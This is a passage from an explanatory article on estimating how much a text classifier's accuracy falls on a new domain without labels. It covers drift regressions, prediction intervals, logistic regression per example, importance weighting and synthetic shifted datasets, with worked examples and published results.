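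predicted drop ± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here n is the number of labelled domains, x is the new domain's drift, x̄ is the average drift of the labelled domains, and s is the typical scatter around the line. The squared distances from the line sum to 0.8, so s = √(0.8 / (n − 2)) = 0.63. The square root in the formula is 1.20. The multiplier t, from a standard table, is 4.30 for four domains. The interval is 7.7 ± 3.3, or about 4.4 to 11.0 points.

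The interval excludes zero, so four domains are enough to conclude that accuracy on books will probably fall, but not to tell whether it will fall to 87% or to 80%, and the shop might well act differently in those two cases. The interval is wide mostly because t is large with so few domains. With 22 labelled domains, the same scatter and a similar range of drift, t would be 2.09 and the interval would narrow to about 6.3 to 9.1. With three domains, at drifts of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, t would be 12.7 and the interval would run from about −2.3 to 17.7, which is too wide to give almost any information.

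The line is also unreliable outside the range of the labelled domains. At zero drift, where reviews are just like the training data and the drop should be zero, it predicts a drop of −11 points, which is an 11-point gain. The true relation must therefore bend somewhere below a drift of 0.6. The prediction interval doesn't account for this bend because its formula assumes a straight line.

### How close the estimates have come

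Researchers predicted accuracy from domain similarity well before neural networks became dominant in language processing. In 2008, Ravi, Knight and Soricut did so for parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues describe the 2008 measure as based on cross-entropy.

Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, fitted lines that predict accuracy from drift for three part-of-speech taggers. Later work usually predicts the drop in accuracy instead. They divided books and periodicals from the British National Corpus into nine subject domains, such as applied science and leisure, and tested each tagger on all 72 ordered pairs of different domains. Out of six kinds of measure based on word frequencies, they chose Rényi divergence with α = 0.99 because it gave the best linear fit. Its correlation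 with accuracy was 0.91 for a tagger that gives each word its most common tag, and 0.93 for each of the two machine-learning taggers.

For the most accurate tagger, accuracy varied by 4.93 points across the pairs, and the 95% prediction intervals were on average 1.59 points wide, so the middle of an interval should rarely be off by more than 0.8 points. The error is probably larger for a new domain, because Van Asch and Daelemans calculated each interval from the 71 other pairs, seven of which had the same test domain. A user with an unlabelled domain has no such pairs. The "correct" tags also came from automatic taggers instead of people, so the experiment measured how well one tagger could reproduce the output of others.

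Elsahar and Gallé's test is closer to real use because they leave the target domain out when they fit the line. Their models are LSTMs, a type of neural network common before BERT. For sentiment, they combined 21 categories of Amazon reviews with restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and film reviews from IMDB. Each of the 23 domains served as the source for the 22 others, which gives 506 shifts. For part-of-speech tagging, eight domains of English text gave 56 shifts. Their baseline predicts the mean drop over the labelled domains. When accuracy usually falls, this is harder to beat than a baseline that predicts no drop.

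They also tried measures that depend on the model's outputs. One is the fall in the model's average confidence from source to target. Another is reverse classification accuracy, in which the model labels the target texts and a second model trains on those labels. The measure is how much worse the second model does than the first on labelled source texts. The errors below are in percentage points.

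| Basis of the prediction | Sentiment, MAE | Sentiment, largest error | Tagging, MAE | Tagging, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 2.88 | 7.17 | 1.08 | 1.58 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.85 | 8.86 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| All measures together | 2.22 | 5.02 | 1.03 | 1.78 |

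On sentiment, PAD* cut the average error by more than half, to 2.15 points. Some of the remaining error is probably in the measured accuracy rather than the prediction, because each test set had only 1,000 reviews. With that many reviews, the measured accuracy of a model that is 85% accurate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. PAD, which uses only the raw text, did almost as well as PAD* here, but it became useless when Elsahar and Gallé added artificial tags that identified the domain.

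The tagging results are much weaker. PAD* improved on the baseline by only 0.17 points, and PAD was worse than the baseline, though the paper describes all its measures as clear improvements. The largest errors in the table are probably averages over groups of shifts, so single predictions may have missed by more. If they were single errors, an average error of 0.89 with a largest error of 0.99 would mean that nearly all 56 predictions missed by about the same amount.

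The gain on tagging was small partly because the drops were so similar that their mean was already a good guess. Rammouz and colleagues found the same difficulty in a related problem, ranking domains by accuracy without labels. Across 15 cities, the accuracy of classifiers for offensive tweets had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best method's ranking had an average correlation of 0.635 with the true one. Across 15 Amazon categories, the standard deviation was 1.5 points and the best correlation was 0.392. When they artificially widened the gaps between domains, correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. A regression therefore helps most when accuracy varies a lot between domains, which is also when the shop most needs an estimate.

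Using all the measures together was no better than using PAD* alone on either task. Elsahar and Gallé suggest that there were too few data points, since each added measure needs its own coefficient and the tagging lines were fitted to only six domains.

They also repeated the experiment with random subsets of the labelled domains. The error fell as the number of domains rose, but they judged it acceptable with as few as three. That error is an average over many shifts, so it can be modest even though the interval for three domains in the worked example is very wide. The shop might get a good estimate from three departments, but it could hardly tell from those three points whether the estimate was good.

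### Why each model needs its own line

When Elsahar and Gallé plotted all the sentiment shifts together, accuracy tended to fall more as drift increased, but the trend differed between source domains. They consider this unsurprising because every measure they tested except PAD depends on the model.

Even PAD needs a separate line for each model, because the PAD between electronics and books is the same in both directions but the accuracy drop may differ. Suppose an electronics model loses 3 points on books, and a books model loses 8 points on electronics. A shared line predicts the same drop for both, so its two errors add up to at least 5 points, while separate lines can fit both drops.

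If the shop retrains its classifier, it has to measure the drops in accuracy again and fit a new line. With PAD*, it also has to recalculate the drift, because the model's representation has changed. This takes computing time but no new annotation, because the shop can reuse the labelled reviews from the other departments.

### Choosing the drift measure

The choice of measure can decide whether the line is any use. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 measures on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in text) and sentiment classification. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on each source domain and correlated the drops with each measure over 130 shifts in total. These are some of the correlations:

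| Measure | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| JS divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| KL divergence | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| CORAL | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
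| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Vocabulary overlap has negative correlations because it falls as drift grows, and it did about as well as PAD. PAD was the best measure for tagging, MMD with a rational quadratic kernel was best for named entities, and Rényi divergence was best for sentiment, barely ahead of KL and JS. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues recommend JS divergence as a strong, easily computed baseline. They call cosine distance unreliable despite its popularity, and its correlations were near zero on two of the three tasks. MMD's results depended heavily on the kernel. The Gaussian kernel did better on tagging and the rational quadratic kernel did much better on named entities, so a user would have to know which one suits the task.

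The differences between good measures may be partly chance. The sentiment experiment had only five domains, which make 20 ordered pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.716 would run from about 0.40 to 0.88, and PAD's 0.538 is well inside that interval. Each domain appears in eight of the pairs, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

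A correlation of 0.5 also improves prediction only slightly. With a correlation of r, the scatter around the best line is √(1 − r²) times the original spread of the drops. For PAD on tagging that is √(1 − 0.477²) = 0.88, so the line's typical error is only 12% smaller than the error from predicting the mean. When the line is fitted to only six points, chance errors in the slope can easily cancel so small a gain. This may explain why PAD had the best correlation on tagging here but predicted less accurately than the mean in Elsahar and Gallé's experiment, which used the same eight domains.

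For Van Asch and Daelemans's machine-learning taggers, with r = 0.93, the line removed 63% of the spread. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used the same Rényi divergence, with the same α, and found a correlation of only 0.392 on tagging. The difference between the models probably matters. The older taggers learned everything from the source domain, so a word missing there was likely to cause an error. DistilBERT was pretrained on a large amount of general text, so it may have learned words that are missing from the fine-tuning data. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues also give a single correlation for each task, which suggests that they pooled models trained on different sources. If each model has its own trend, pooling makes the correlation weaker than a user would see for a single model.

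### One dataset can hold several domains

Every point in the regression stands for a whole dataset, although the silhouette coefficients that Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues calculated showed heavy overlap between datasets. For one text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its own dataset and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other dataset:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

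If a book review's average distance is 0.5 to other book reviews and 0.4 to electronics reviews, its silhouette coefficient is (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2, so by this measure it belongs with the electronics reviews. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues averaged silhouette coefficients over five samples of 200 texts and concluded that a dataset is not a single domain.

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues suggest that drift predicts the drop better when datasets are better separated, because correlations were higher on tasks with such datasets. Their results for JS divergence fit this, since sentiment had the highest silhouette and the highest correlation, and tagging had the lowest of both. For CORAL, however, correlations were lower on tasks with better-separated datasets. Named entity recognition had the least separated datasets (−0.28) and the highest correlation (0.484), while sentiment had the best separated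 ones (−0.14) and the lowest correlation (0.267). So the evidence that separation matters for the regression is mixed. They also mention other possible confounding factors, such as differences in label proportions.

Mixed datasets can cause trouble whatever explains the correlations. A labelled set of book reviews that is mostly about wiring handbooks will have low drift and a small drop in accuracy. If customers later buy mostly poetry, the old point for "books" will no longer describe the department's reviews. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues recommend grouping texts by their representations and using the groups as domains. The shop could then fit its line to groups of similar reviews, if each group has enough labelled reviews for a usable accuracy figure.

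### Learning one regression for many models

A line fitted to a handful of domains is very uncertain, so one improvement is to create more labelled domains. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models*, for models that turn a plain-language question into a database query. They used language models to generate 3.4 million pairs of questions and correct queries over about 24,600 databases, for less than $1,000. They then drew 30,000 sample sets of up to 10,000 pairs each, and used each set as one point in the regression. Because the sets share many of the same pairs, they carry less information than 30,000 separate domains would, but they cover far more kinds of drift than eight or 23 datasets.

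Their method, FusionSQL, replaces the single drift value with three groups of numbers, called shift descriptors. It calculates them from the embeddings in the text-to-SQL model's last layer, so like PAD* it needs access to the model's internals:

- **Fréchet descriptor:** how far the means and variances of the embeddings have moved from those of the training data.
- **Mahalanobis descriptor:** how far the new embeddings lie from the training mean, in units of the training data's standard deviation. It includes both the average and the spread of these distances, so it picks up unusual questions.
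- **Sliced Wasserstein descriptor:** how much the shape of the distribution has changed. FusionSQL projects both sets of embeddings onto several directions, sorts the values in each direction and compares them.

A small neural network replaces the straight line and learns to predict execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the correct query. Pham and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five text-to-SQL models and tested the networks on established benchmarks. The average MAE was 2.1 points when the source and target benchmarks were similar and 3.7 to 5.3 points on four harder shifts. The best competing method, which uses a language model as a judge, had errors of 4.9 points on the easier shift and 10.1 to 14.6 points on the harder ones.

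FusionSQL in this form still requires a regression for each model. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that work with MetaEvaluator, which learns the relation between drift and accuracy from a pool of reference models. It uses the same three descriptors and a similar neural network, with a second input, a list of 512 numbers called the context vector. All models share the network, but each has its own context vector, which serves the same purpose as the slope and intercept in a separate line for each model.

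Training alternates between adjusting each reference model's context vector, with the network fixed, so that the predictions match that model's known accuracies, and improving the network on different sample sets, with the context vectors fixed. For a new model, MetaEvaluator measures the model's accuracy on labelled synthetic data and adjusts a fresh context vector in about three steps. It then calculates the descriptors for the unlabelled data and predicts the model's accuracy on that data. The method needs labels, but it uses the same synthetic ones every time, and each new model takes one or two minutes.

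On five text-to-SQL models that were not in the reference pool, with between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, the MAE was as follows:

| Method | How it works | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | Shared regression with a context vector for each model | 3.66 |
| NL2SQL-BUGS | Detects errors in individual queries | 9.61 |
| Top-k | Averages the new model's accuracy on the labelled sets with the most similar descriptors | 9.74 |
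| AutoEval | Estimates accuracy from the distance between distributions, for one model at a time | 12.02 |
| ATC | Uses a confidence threshold | 17.72 |

The comparison with Top-k is the most informative, because Top-k uses the same descriptors and labelled data as MetaEvaluator and lacks only the learned regression. The baselines don't include the mean accuracy over the labelled sets, which would also have been a useful comparison because that simple guess was hard to beat on tagging.

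Much of the gain seems to come from adjusting only the context vector. Pham and colleagues also tested MAML, a standard method that adjusts the whole network for each new model. Its error was 11.63 points, compared with 3.26 for MetaEvaluator in the same experiment. Adjusting fewer numbers leaves less room to overfit, just as a straight line is less likely than a complicated curve to overfit a few points.

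MetaEvaluator also worked on models that return only text, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a separate BERT model supplying the embeddings. Its average error was 4.71 points, compared with 10.87 for the best baseline. Drift has a looser meaning for these models because their developers don't publish the training data, so other text has to stand in for it. The descriptors also reflect what a model writes as well as what it receives.

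The method's accuracy depends on how well the reference pool covers the new models. The MAE was 3.06 points when at least 75% of the tested architectures also occurred in the pool, and 7.47 points when fewer than 25% did. Reducing the synthetic data to a quarter of its coverage or less raised the error to 6.84 points. For an unusual model or database, the error is therefore likely to be closer to 7 points than to 3. That is still better than the baselines' averages, but too large to detect a small drop in accuracy.

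### Regressions on other language tasks

The same approach extends to tasks that aren't scored by accuracy. *Word Matters* (2024) fits a line relating word overlap between domains to how well Bloom-1.1B, a small language model, adapts to summarizing texts in them, and uses it to roughly estimate performance on an untested domain. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024) predicts translation quality from the JS divergence between domains, using cubic and logarithmic curves as well as lines. Fitting a separate curve for each language did not improve the predictions much, so separate fits may be needed only when the models differ.

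*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) provides evidence on chatbots. For each new prompt, it compares the answer of a model trained on older prompts with that of a model trained on data from the same period as the new prompt, and GPT-4o judges which is better. As the gap between training and evaluation grew from month to month, both the drift and the share of comparisons the older model lost increased. Results were similar across user groups and regions. As in Koh and colleagues' experiment on clothing reviews, the comparison with a freshly trained model keeps the effect of harder prompts from being mistaken for the effect of drift. But the correlation over time is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two quantities that grow from month to month will correlate.

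More drift doesn't always go with a larger drop. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated text on output from language models whose text was not in their training data. It measured drift as the KL divergence, Wasserstein distance and Fréchet distance between embeddings, and the drop as a fall in ROC AUC. All three distances correlated negatively with the drop, so text from more distant language models tended to be easier to detect, possibly because it also differs more from human writing. A regression of drop on drift would slope downwards for these detectors, and a user would need labelled text from several language models to discover this.

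## How is it predicted when only one labelled evaluation set exists?

If the shop has labels only for its electronics reviews, it can't fit a line, because it has only one point, with almost no drift and an accuracy drop of zero. Splitting the labelled set at random wouldn't help, because each part would have about the same drift as the whole set, and the differences in accuracy between the parts would be noise.

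Chang and colleagues therefore fit their regression to single examples, in four steps:

1. Calculate the drift of each labelled in-domain example from the training data.
2. Record a 1 for each example the model labelled correctly and a 0 for each one it got wrong, and fit a logistic regression that predicts this record from the drift.
3. Calculate the drift of each unlabelled example from the new domain, and use the regression to convert it into a probability that the model is right.
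4. Average these probabilities to get the estimated accuracy.

A straight line fitted to zeros and ones can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of a correct label and v is the drift:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bv, so p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

Fitting chooses the a and b that make the observed right and wrong labels most probable. Suppose it gives log-odds of 4 − 0.25v for the shop's classifier, and three book reviews have vocabulary drifts of 8, 10 and 12. Their log-odds are 2, 1.5 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.881, 0.818 and 0.731. The average probability is 0.810, so the estimated accuracy on these reviews is 81.0%.

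The method needs the drift of every example, not just the dataset's average. Putting the mean drift of 10 into the formula gives 81.8%, which differs from the average of the examples' probabilities because the curve bends. The gap grows as the drifts spread out. Reviews with drifts of 2, 10 and 18 also have a mean of 10, but their average probability is 72.2%.

In the usual kind of logistic regression, the predicted probabilities average to the model's accuracy on the examples used for fitting. If the slope b is zero, every new example gets a probability equal to that accuracy, so the method makes the same prediction as the no-drop baseline.

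The same regression can take several drift measures at once, each with its own slope. Chang and colleagues combined vocabulary, structural and semantic drift this way. They left out interaction terms, which would let the effect of one measure depend on the value of another, because these terms generally made out-of-domain predictions worse.

### What has to stay the same between domains

The method assumes that, at any given drift value, the model is right equally often in both domains. For example, if the model correctly labels 82% of electronics reviews with a drift of 10, the method assumes it does the same for book reviews with that drift. Accuracy can then differ between the domains only because high drift values are more common in one of them. If the assumption is wrong, the resulting errors at different drift values might cancel out in the average, but there is no general reason to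 expect this.

Covariate shift does not guarantee this. It keeps the chance of a correct label, c(x), fixed for each particular text x, but many different texts share the same drift value, and the mix of those texts can change:

chance of being right at drift v = Σ c(x) P(x | drift = v)

Suppose half of the electronics reviews with a drift of 10 are short and blunt, and the other half are long and balanced. If the model is right on 95% of the short reviews and 75% of the long ones, its accuracy on all of them is 85%. If only a fifth of the book reviews with a drift of 10 are short, its accuracy on those is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%. The regression still predicts 85%, even though c(x) has not changed for any text.

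The assumption would hold if the drift value captured everything about a text that affects the model's chance of being right, or if texts with the same drift value were equally varied in both domains. A single number for how rare a review's words are can hardly capture everything that affects accuracy. Using three measures probably helps, since texts that match on all three have more in common than texts that match on one.

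Calibration methods have the same weakness. They fit a function that converts a model's confidence into a probability of being right. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) describes how a function fitted on source data becomes miscalibrated on the target data even when P(y|x) is unchanged. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) warns that methods that ignore covariate shift can overestimate certainty.

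The second difficulty is that in-domain examples mostly have low drift, so the regression has to extend to values for which it has little or no data. For example, two curves with log-odds of 4 − 0.25v and 3.2 − 0.15v, where v is the drift, give probabilities that differ by at most 1.2 percentage points for drifts between 7 and 9. A labelled set in that range could hardly distinguish them, but at a drift of 14 the first gives 62% and the second 75%.

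If the model is right on 88% of 2,000 labelled examples, the standard error of the slope is roughly 0.07 for each standard deviation of in-domain drift. For new texts that lie two standard deviations further out on average, the error in the slope alone gives the predicted accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, or about 0.5 points with 20,000 labelled examples. But more in-domain labels would not correct a curve that has the wrong shape outside the in-domain range.

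Chang and colleagues suggest that more complex classifiers, such as XGBoost, might improve the predictions. XGBoost might fit the in-domain data better, but it combines many decision trees, which normally give every value beyond the fitted range the same prediction as the value at its edge. Its predicted accuracy would therefore stop falling at the edge of the labelled data's range.

### How close the estimates came

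Chang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa-base, which has about 123 million parameters, on three collections of data:

- **Product categories.** They sampled up to 100,000 Amazon reviews from each of 43 categories and trained one model per category. If they tested every model on all the other categories, that makes 1,806 shifts.
- **Review years.** Each year from 2001 to 2015 supplied about 33,000 training reviews and 5,000 evaluation reviews. They tested each model only on later years, as a deployed model would be used, which makes 105 shifts.
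- **MultiNLI.** The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences come from ten genres, including government documents and telephone conversations. Five genres have training data, and all ten have about 2,000 evaluation examples. Chang and colleagues trained five models for each training genre.

Both sets of reviews have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in every domain. This removes label shift, which a real shop would probably face.

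Each regression was fitted only to in-domain examples and then used to predict accuracy on the other domains. The table shows the RMSE of these predictions as a percentage of the RMSE of a baseline that assumes no drop in accuracy. A value above 100% means the regression had a larger error than the baseline.

| Drift measure in the regression | Categories | Years | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | 98.4% | 106.2% | 118.8% |
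| Cross-entropy of all words | 71.4% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Embedding distance before fine-tuning | 93.6% | 91.8% | 107.5% |
| The three measures above together | 70.3% | 142.1% | 99.8% |
| Vocabulary drift | 51.8% | 105.8% | 81.5% |
| Structural drift | 91.4% | 146.1% | 80.6% |
| Semantic drift | 58.4% | 110.4% | 79.1% |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |

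Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues recommended JS divergence as a baseline for whole datasets. Here it was useless or harmful, as expected given its trouble with short texts. Restricting the cross-entropy to content words, the main difference between the second row and vocabulary drift, helped on categories and MultiNLI but not on years.

The best single measure was different in each column, and a user with one labelled set cannot tell which one to choose. The combination of vocabulary, structural and semantic drift was within two percentage points of the best single measure on categories and MultiNLI, and it beat all of them on years. Combining measures doesn't always help, though, since the three earlier measures together did much worse on years than any one of them.

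The paper's abstract reports a mean decrease in error of 16.8%. This appears to compare the combination with the best single earlier measure on each collection. The error falls from 71.4% to 52.4% of the baseline on categories, from 91.8% to 84.8% on years and from 96.8% to 81.0% on MultiNLI. These are relative decreases of 26.6%, 7.6% and 16.3%, which average to the reported figure, allowing for rounding. Because that figure is a share of an error that was often already small, it gives little indication of how many points of accuracy the method gains.

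The baseline error (RMSE) is calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the changes in accuracy, because its square equals the sum of their squares. For categories, √(1.04² + 1.02²) is about 1.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other values in the table below, which are also in percentage points.

| | Categories | Years | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy ± standard deviation | −1.04 ± 1.02 | −0.20 ± 0.57 | −1.83 ± 2.91 |
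| RMSE of the no-drop baseline | 1.46 | 0.60 | 3.44 |
| RMSE with the three new drift measures | 0.76 | 0.51 | 2.78 |
| RMSE of always predicting the mean change | 1.02 | 0.57 | 2.91 |

The method reduces prediction error by about 0.7 points on categories, 0.1 on years and 0.7 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, subtracting 1.83 points from every in-domain accuracy would achieve most of this gain. The regression still helps, because someone with only one labelled set couldn't know to subtract 1.83 points. But the drift measures were evidently little help in predicting which genres would have larger drops in accuracy. They were more useful on categories, where the error was a quarter lower than with the constant correction.

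The year-to-year result may be mostly noise. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in both years, its measured accuracies on two sets of 5,000 reviews typically differ by about 0.6 points by chance, as much as the baseline's entire error. If its true accuracy is 95%, they typically differ by about 0.4 points. No drift measure could predict these chance differences, so this collection can't really show whether the method works over time.

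An estimate would be most useful when accuracy drops the most. In one such example from Chang and colleagues, a model trained on telephone conversations fell from 87.9% accuracy to 84.1% when tested on fiction. The estimate from the combined measures was off by 0.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the baseline that assumes no drop and 7.2 for distances in the fine-tuned model's own embeddings.

### Reweighting the labelled examples

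Another way to use the labelled set is to count some of its examples more heavily than others, so that the set as a whole resembles the new data. This is called importance weighting. The weight of an example is the ratio of its probability in the new domain to its probability in the labelled one:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × correctᵢ, where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_labelled(x)

Suppose 800 of the shop's 1,000 labelled reviews are short and 200 are long, while 40% of the book reviews are short and 60% are long. Short reviews get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and long ones a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the model is 95% accurate on short reviews and 75% accurate on long ones, the weighted accuracy is (800 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 200 × 3 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 83%. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because the 200 long reviews account for 60% of the total weight. By the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000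 weighted reviews give about as precise an estimate as 500 unweighted ones.

For real text the ratio is unknown. A common way to estimate it is to train a domain classifier, as for PAD, on equal numbers of labelled and new texts. If the classifier gives an electronics review a 75% probability of being a book review, the review's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. When PAD is close to 1, nearly all the electronics reviews get weights near zero. The accuracy estimate then depends on the few that look like book reviews, so reweighting is least reliable when drift is large.

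*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which is about recalibrating language models that act as judges, states a further condition for reweighting under covariate shift: the labelled data must cover every kind of input in the new data, because no weight can make up for a missing kind. Differences that don't matter to the task can also ruin the estimate. If every book review contained an ISBN and no electronics review did, reweighting from one to the other would give every labelled review a weight of zero.

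*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) borrows a method that pollsters use to adjust their samples by characteristics such as age. The user writes "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it contains the word "not". Mandoline uses half of the labelled set to learn weights that make the answers match those in the new data, then calculates the weighted accuracy on the other half. It doesn't adjust for anything the questions don't cover. Users can also enter their estimate of each function's error rate, and Mandoline adjusts for it.

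Reweighting makes the same assumption as the drift regression, with slices in place of drift values. The model must be right equally often on labelled and new texts that give the same answers. The slices could even be bands of drift, in which case you would measure the in-domain accuracy in each band and weight it by the band's share of the new data. Logistic regression replaces the bands with a smooth curve, so it can estimate accuracy at drift values that are absent from the labelled set. Reweighting can't, because it has no measured accuracy for those values.

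Mandoline was very accurate when the slices captured the whole shift. Chen and colleagues took online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic and changed how many of them mentioned each of eight identity groups. The unadjusted accuracy was off by 1.62 points, and Mandoline's estimate by 0.12. Simple keyword searches for the groups worked as well as human annotations. Weights from a domain classifier gave an error of 0.03 points. Chen and colleagues made this shift by resampling known groups, so it satisfied the assumption almost by construction.

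A more realistic test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from a single genre, to predict the accuracy of eight models on MultiNLI:

| Method | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted SNLI accuracy | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Weights from a domain classifier | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Mandoline | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The slices here grouped examples by the model's predicted label and by how evenly its probabilities were spread across the labels, so the improvement does not come from input drift alone. Chen and colleagues used the second kind of slice again for sentiment models trained on film reviews. Their estimates were off by an average of 0.2 points on Amazon reviews, 3.8 on Yelp reviews and 4.7 on tweets, where accuracy fell by as much as 23 points.

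Their hardest case shows what happens when the assumption fails. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In SNLI, the second sentence follows from the first in all but 1.7% of such pairs, whereas in HANS it follows in only half. With a single slice for shared words, Mandoline's error was 16.9 points, because the pairs within that slice differed so much between the two datasets. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a domain classifier reduced it to 0.6. But Chen and colleagues had first moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the labelled set. Without those examples, the labelled set would have contained almost no pairs of the kind that needed extra weight.

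Mistaking label shift for covariate shift causes a further error. Suppose the shop's classifier correctly labels 95% of positive reviews and 75% of negative ones, and 80% of electronics reviews are positive, so its accuracy on electronics reviews is 91%. It labels 81% of the electronics reviews positive, but 53% of the book reviews. If the cause is label shift, 40% of the book reviews must be positive, and accuracy on them is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

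Under covariate shift, if all we know about a review is the label it received, "positive" labels are still right 94% of the time and "negative" labels 79% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 87%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) argues more generally that a method that is consistent under one kind of shift will be wrong under the other. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) handles a mixture of the two if only a few features shift along with the labels. Leest and colleagues observe that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly made strong assumptions about the source of a change, whereas population changes and data faults can occur together.

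Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, applied reweighting to CodeLlama, a family of code-writing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They estimated the distribution of prompts in two collections of programming problems and predicted each model's average score on one collection from its results on the other. They capped the largest weights so that a few prompts would not dominate the prediction. The average error was 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. For the smallest model, they also predicted the share of problems solved on the first attempt, with an error of about 2.15 points.

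These errors are small, but so was the difference between the collections. Linear regression, one of the competing methods, had errors of equal size and opposite sign in the two directions for every model. Predicting the source average produces this pattern, so linear regression amounts to a baseline that predicts no drop. Its average error was 1.7 points, and the average error of reweighting was 0.6 points lower.

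### Making many shifted datasets out of one

The remaining option is to create the missing points, as Deng and Zheng (2020) did for images in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*. They started with one labelled set from the same source as the training data. To make each new dataset, they replaced the background of every picture with part of another photograph and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or a different brightness. The original labels still apply because a rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog.

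They made 3,000 datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday objects. For each one, they measured the classifier's accuracy and the Fréchet distance from the training data, which compares the means and covariances of the classifier's embeddings. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both. They fitted a straight line relating distance to accuracy and tested it on five real datasets. They also tested a neural network that took the distance, the means and a compressed form of the covariances as inputs.

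| Real dataset | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line was off by nearly 14 points on both USPS and Caltech, despite the strong correlation on the manufactured datasets. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's pictures have plain backgrounds, which make them very different from the training pictures but also easy to classify. A line that uses only the distance therefore predicts low accuracy on them. The neural network can also use the direction of the drift, and its error on Caltech was 4 points. It needs many manufactured datasets to learn this, whereas the line worked about as well with 50 as with 1,000.

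This approach reduces the need to extrapolate, since the manufactured datasets can have far more drift than the original, but it assumes that the artificial changes resemble the real ones. Deng and Zheng point out that if the new data contained entirely different classes of object, their system would still estimate accuracy, but incorrectly.

Text is harder to change without changing its label. Removing "not" from a review can turn a complaint into praise, and adding spelling mistakes keeps the label but doesn't make an electronics review any more like a book review. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, applied the regression to MultiNLI with BERT and RoBERTa. Their "synthetic" text datasets were mostly existing labelled benchmarks, with some made by rules that add spelling errors or extra words, so in practice the regression is over several labelled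 domains.

On five further datasets of sentence pairs, predictions based on the Fréchet distance had an average error of 17.0 points, twice the 8.5-point error on small photographs in the same study. A measure calculated from the models' outputs reduced the error on sentence pairs to 5.8 points. Pham and colleagues' text-to-SQL evaluators are closer to Deng and Zheng's method, because their generated questions come with correct queries and can differ from the training data in subject as well as surface form.

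## Why can a measure rank examples well and still misjudge accuracy?

The shop can use the regression on single examples to rank new texts by how likely the model is to be right on them, and to estimate the model's accuracy by averaging the predicted probabilities. The ranking can be good even when the accuracy estimate is badly wrong.

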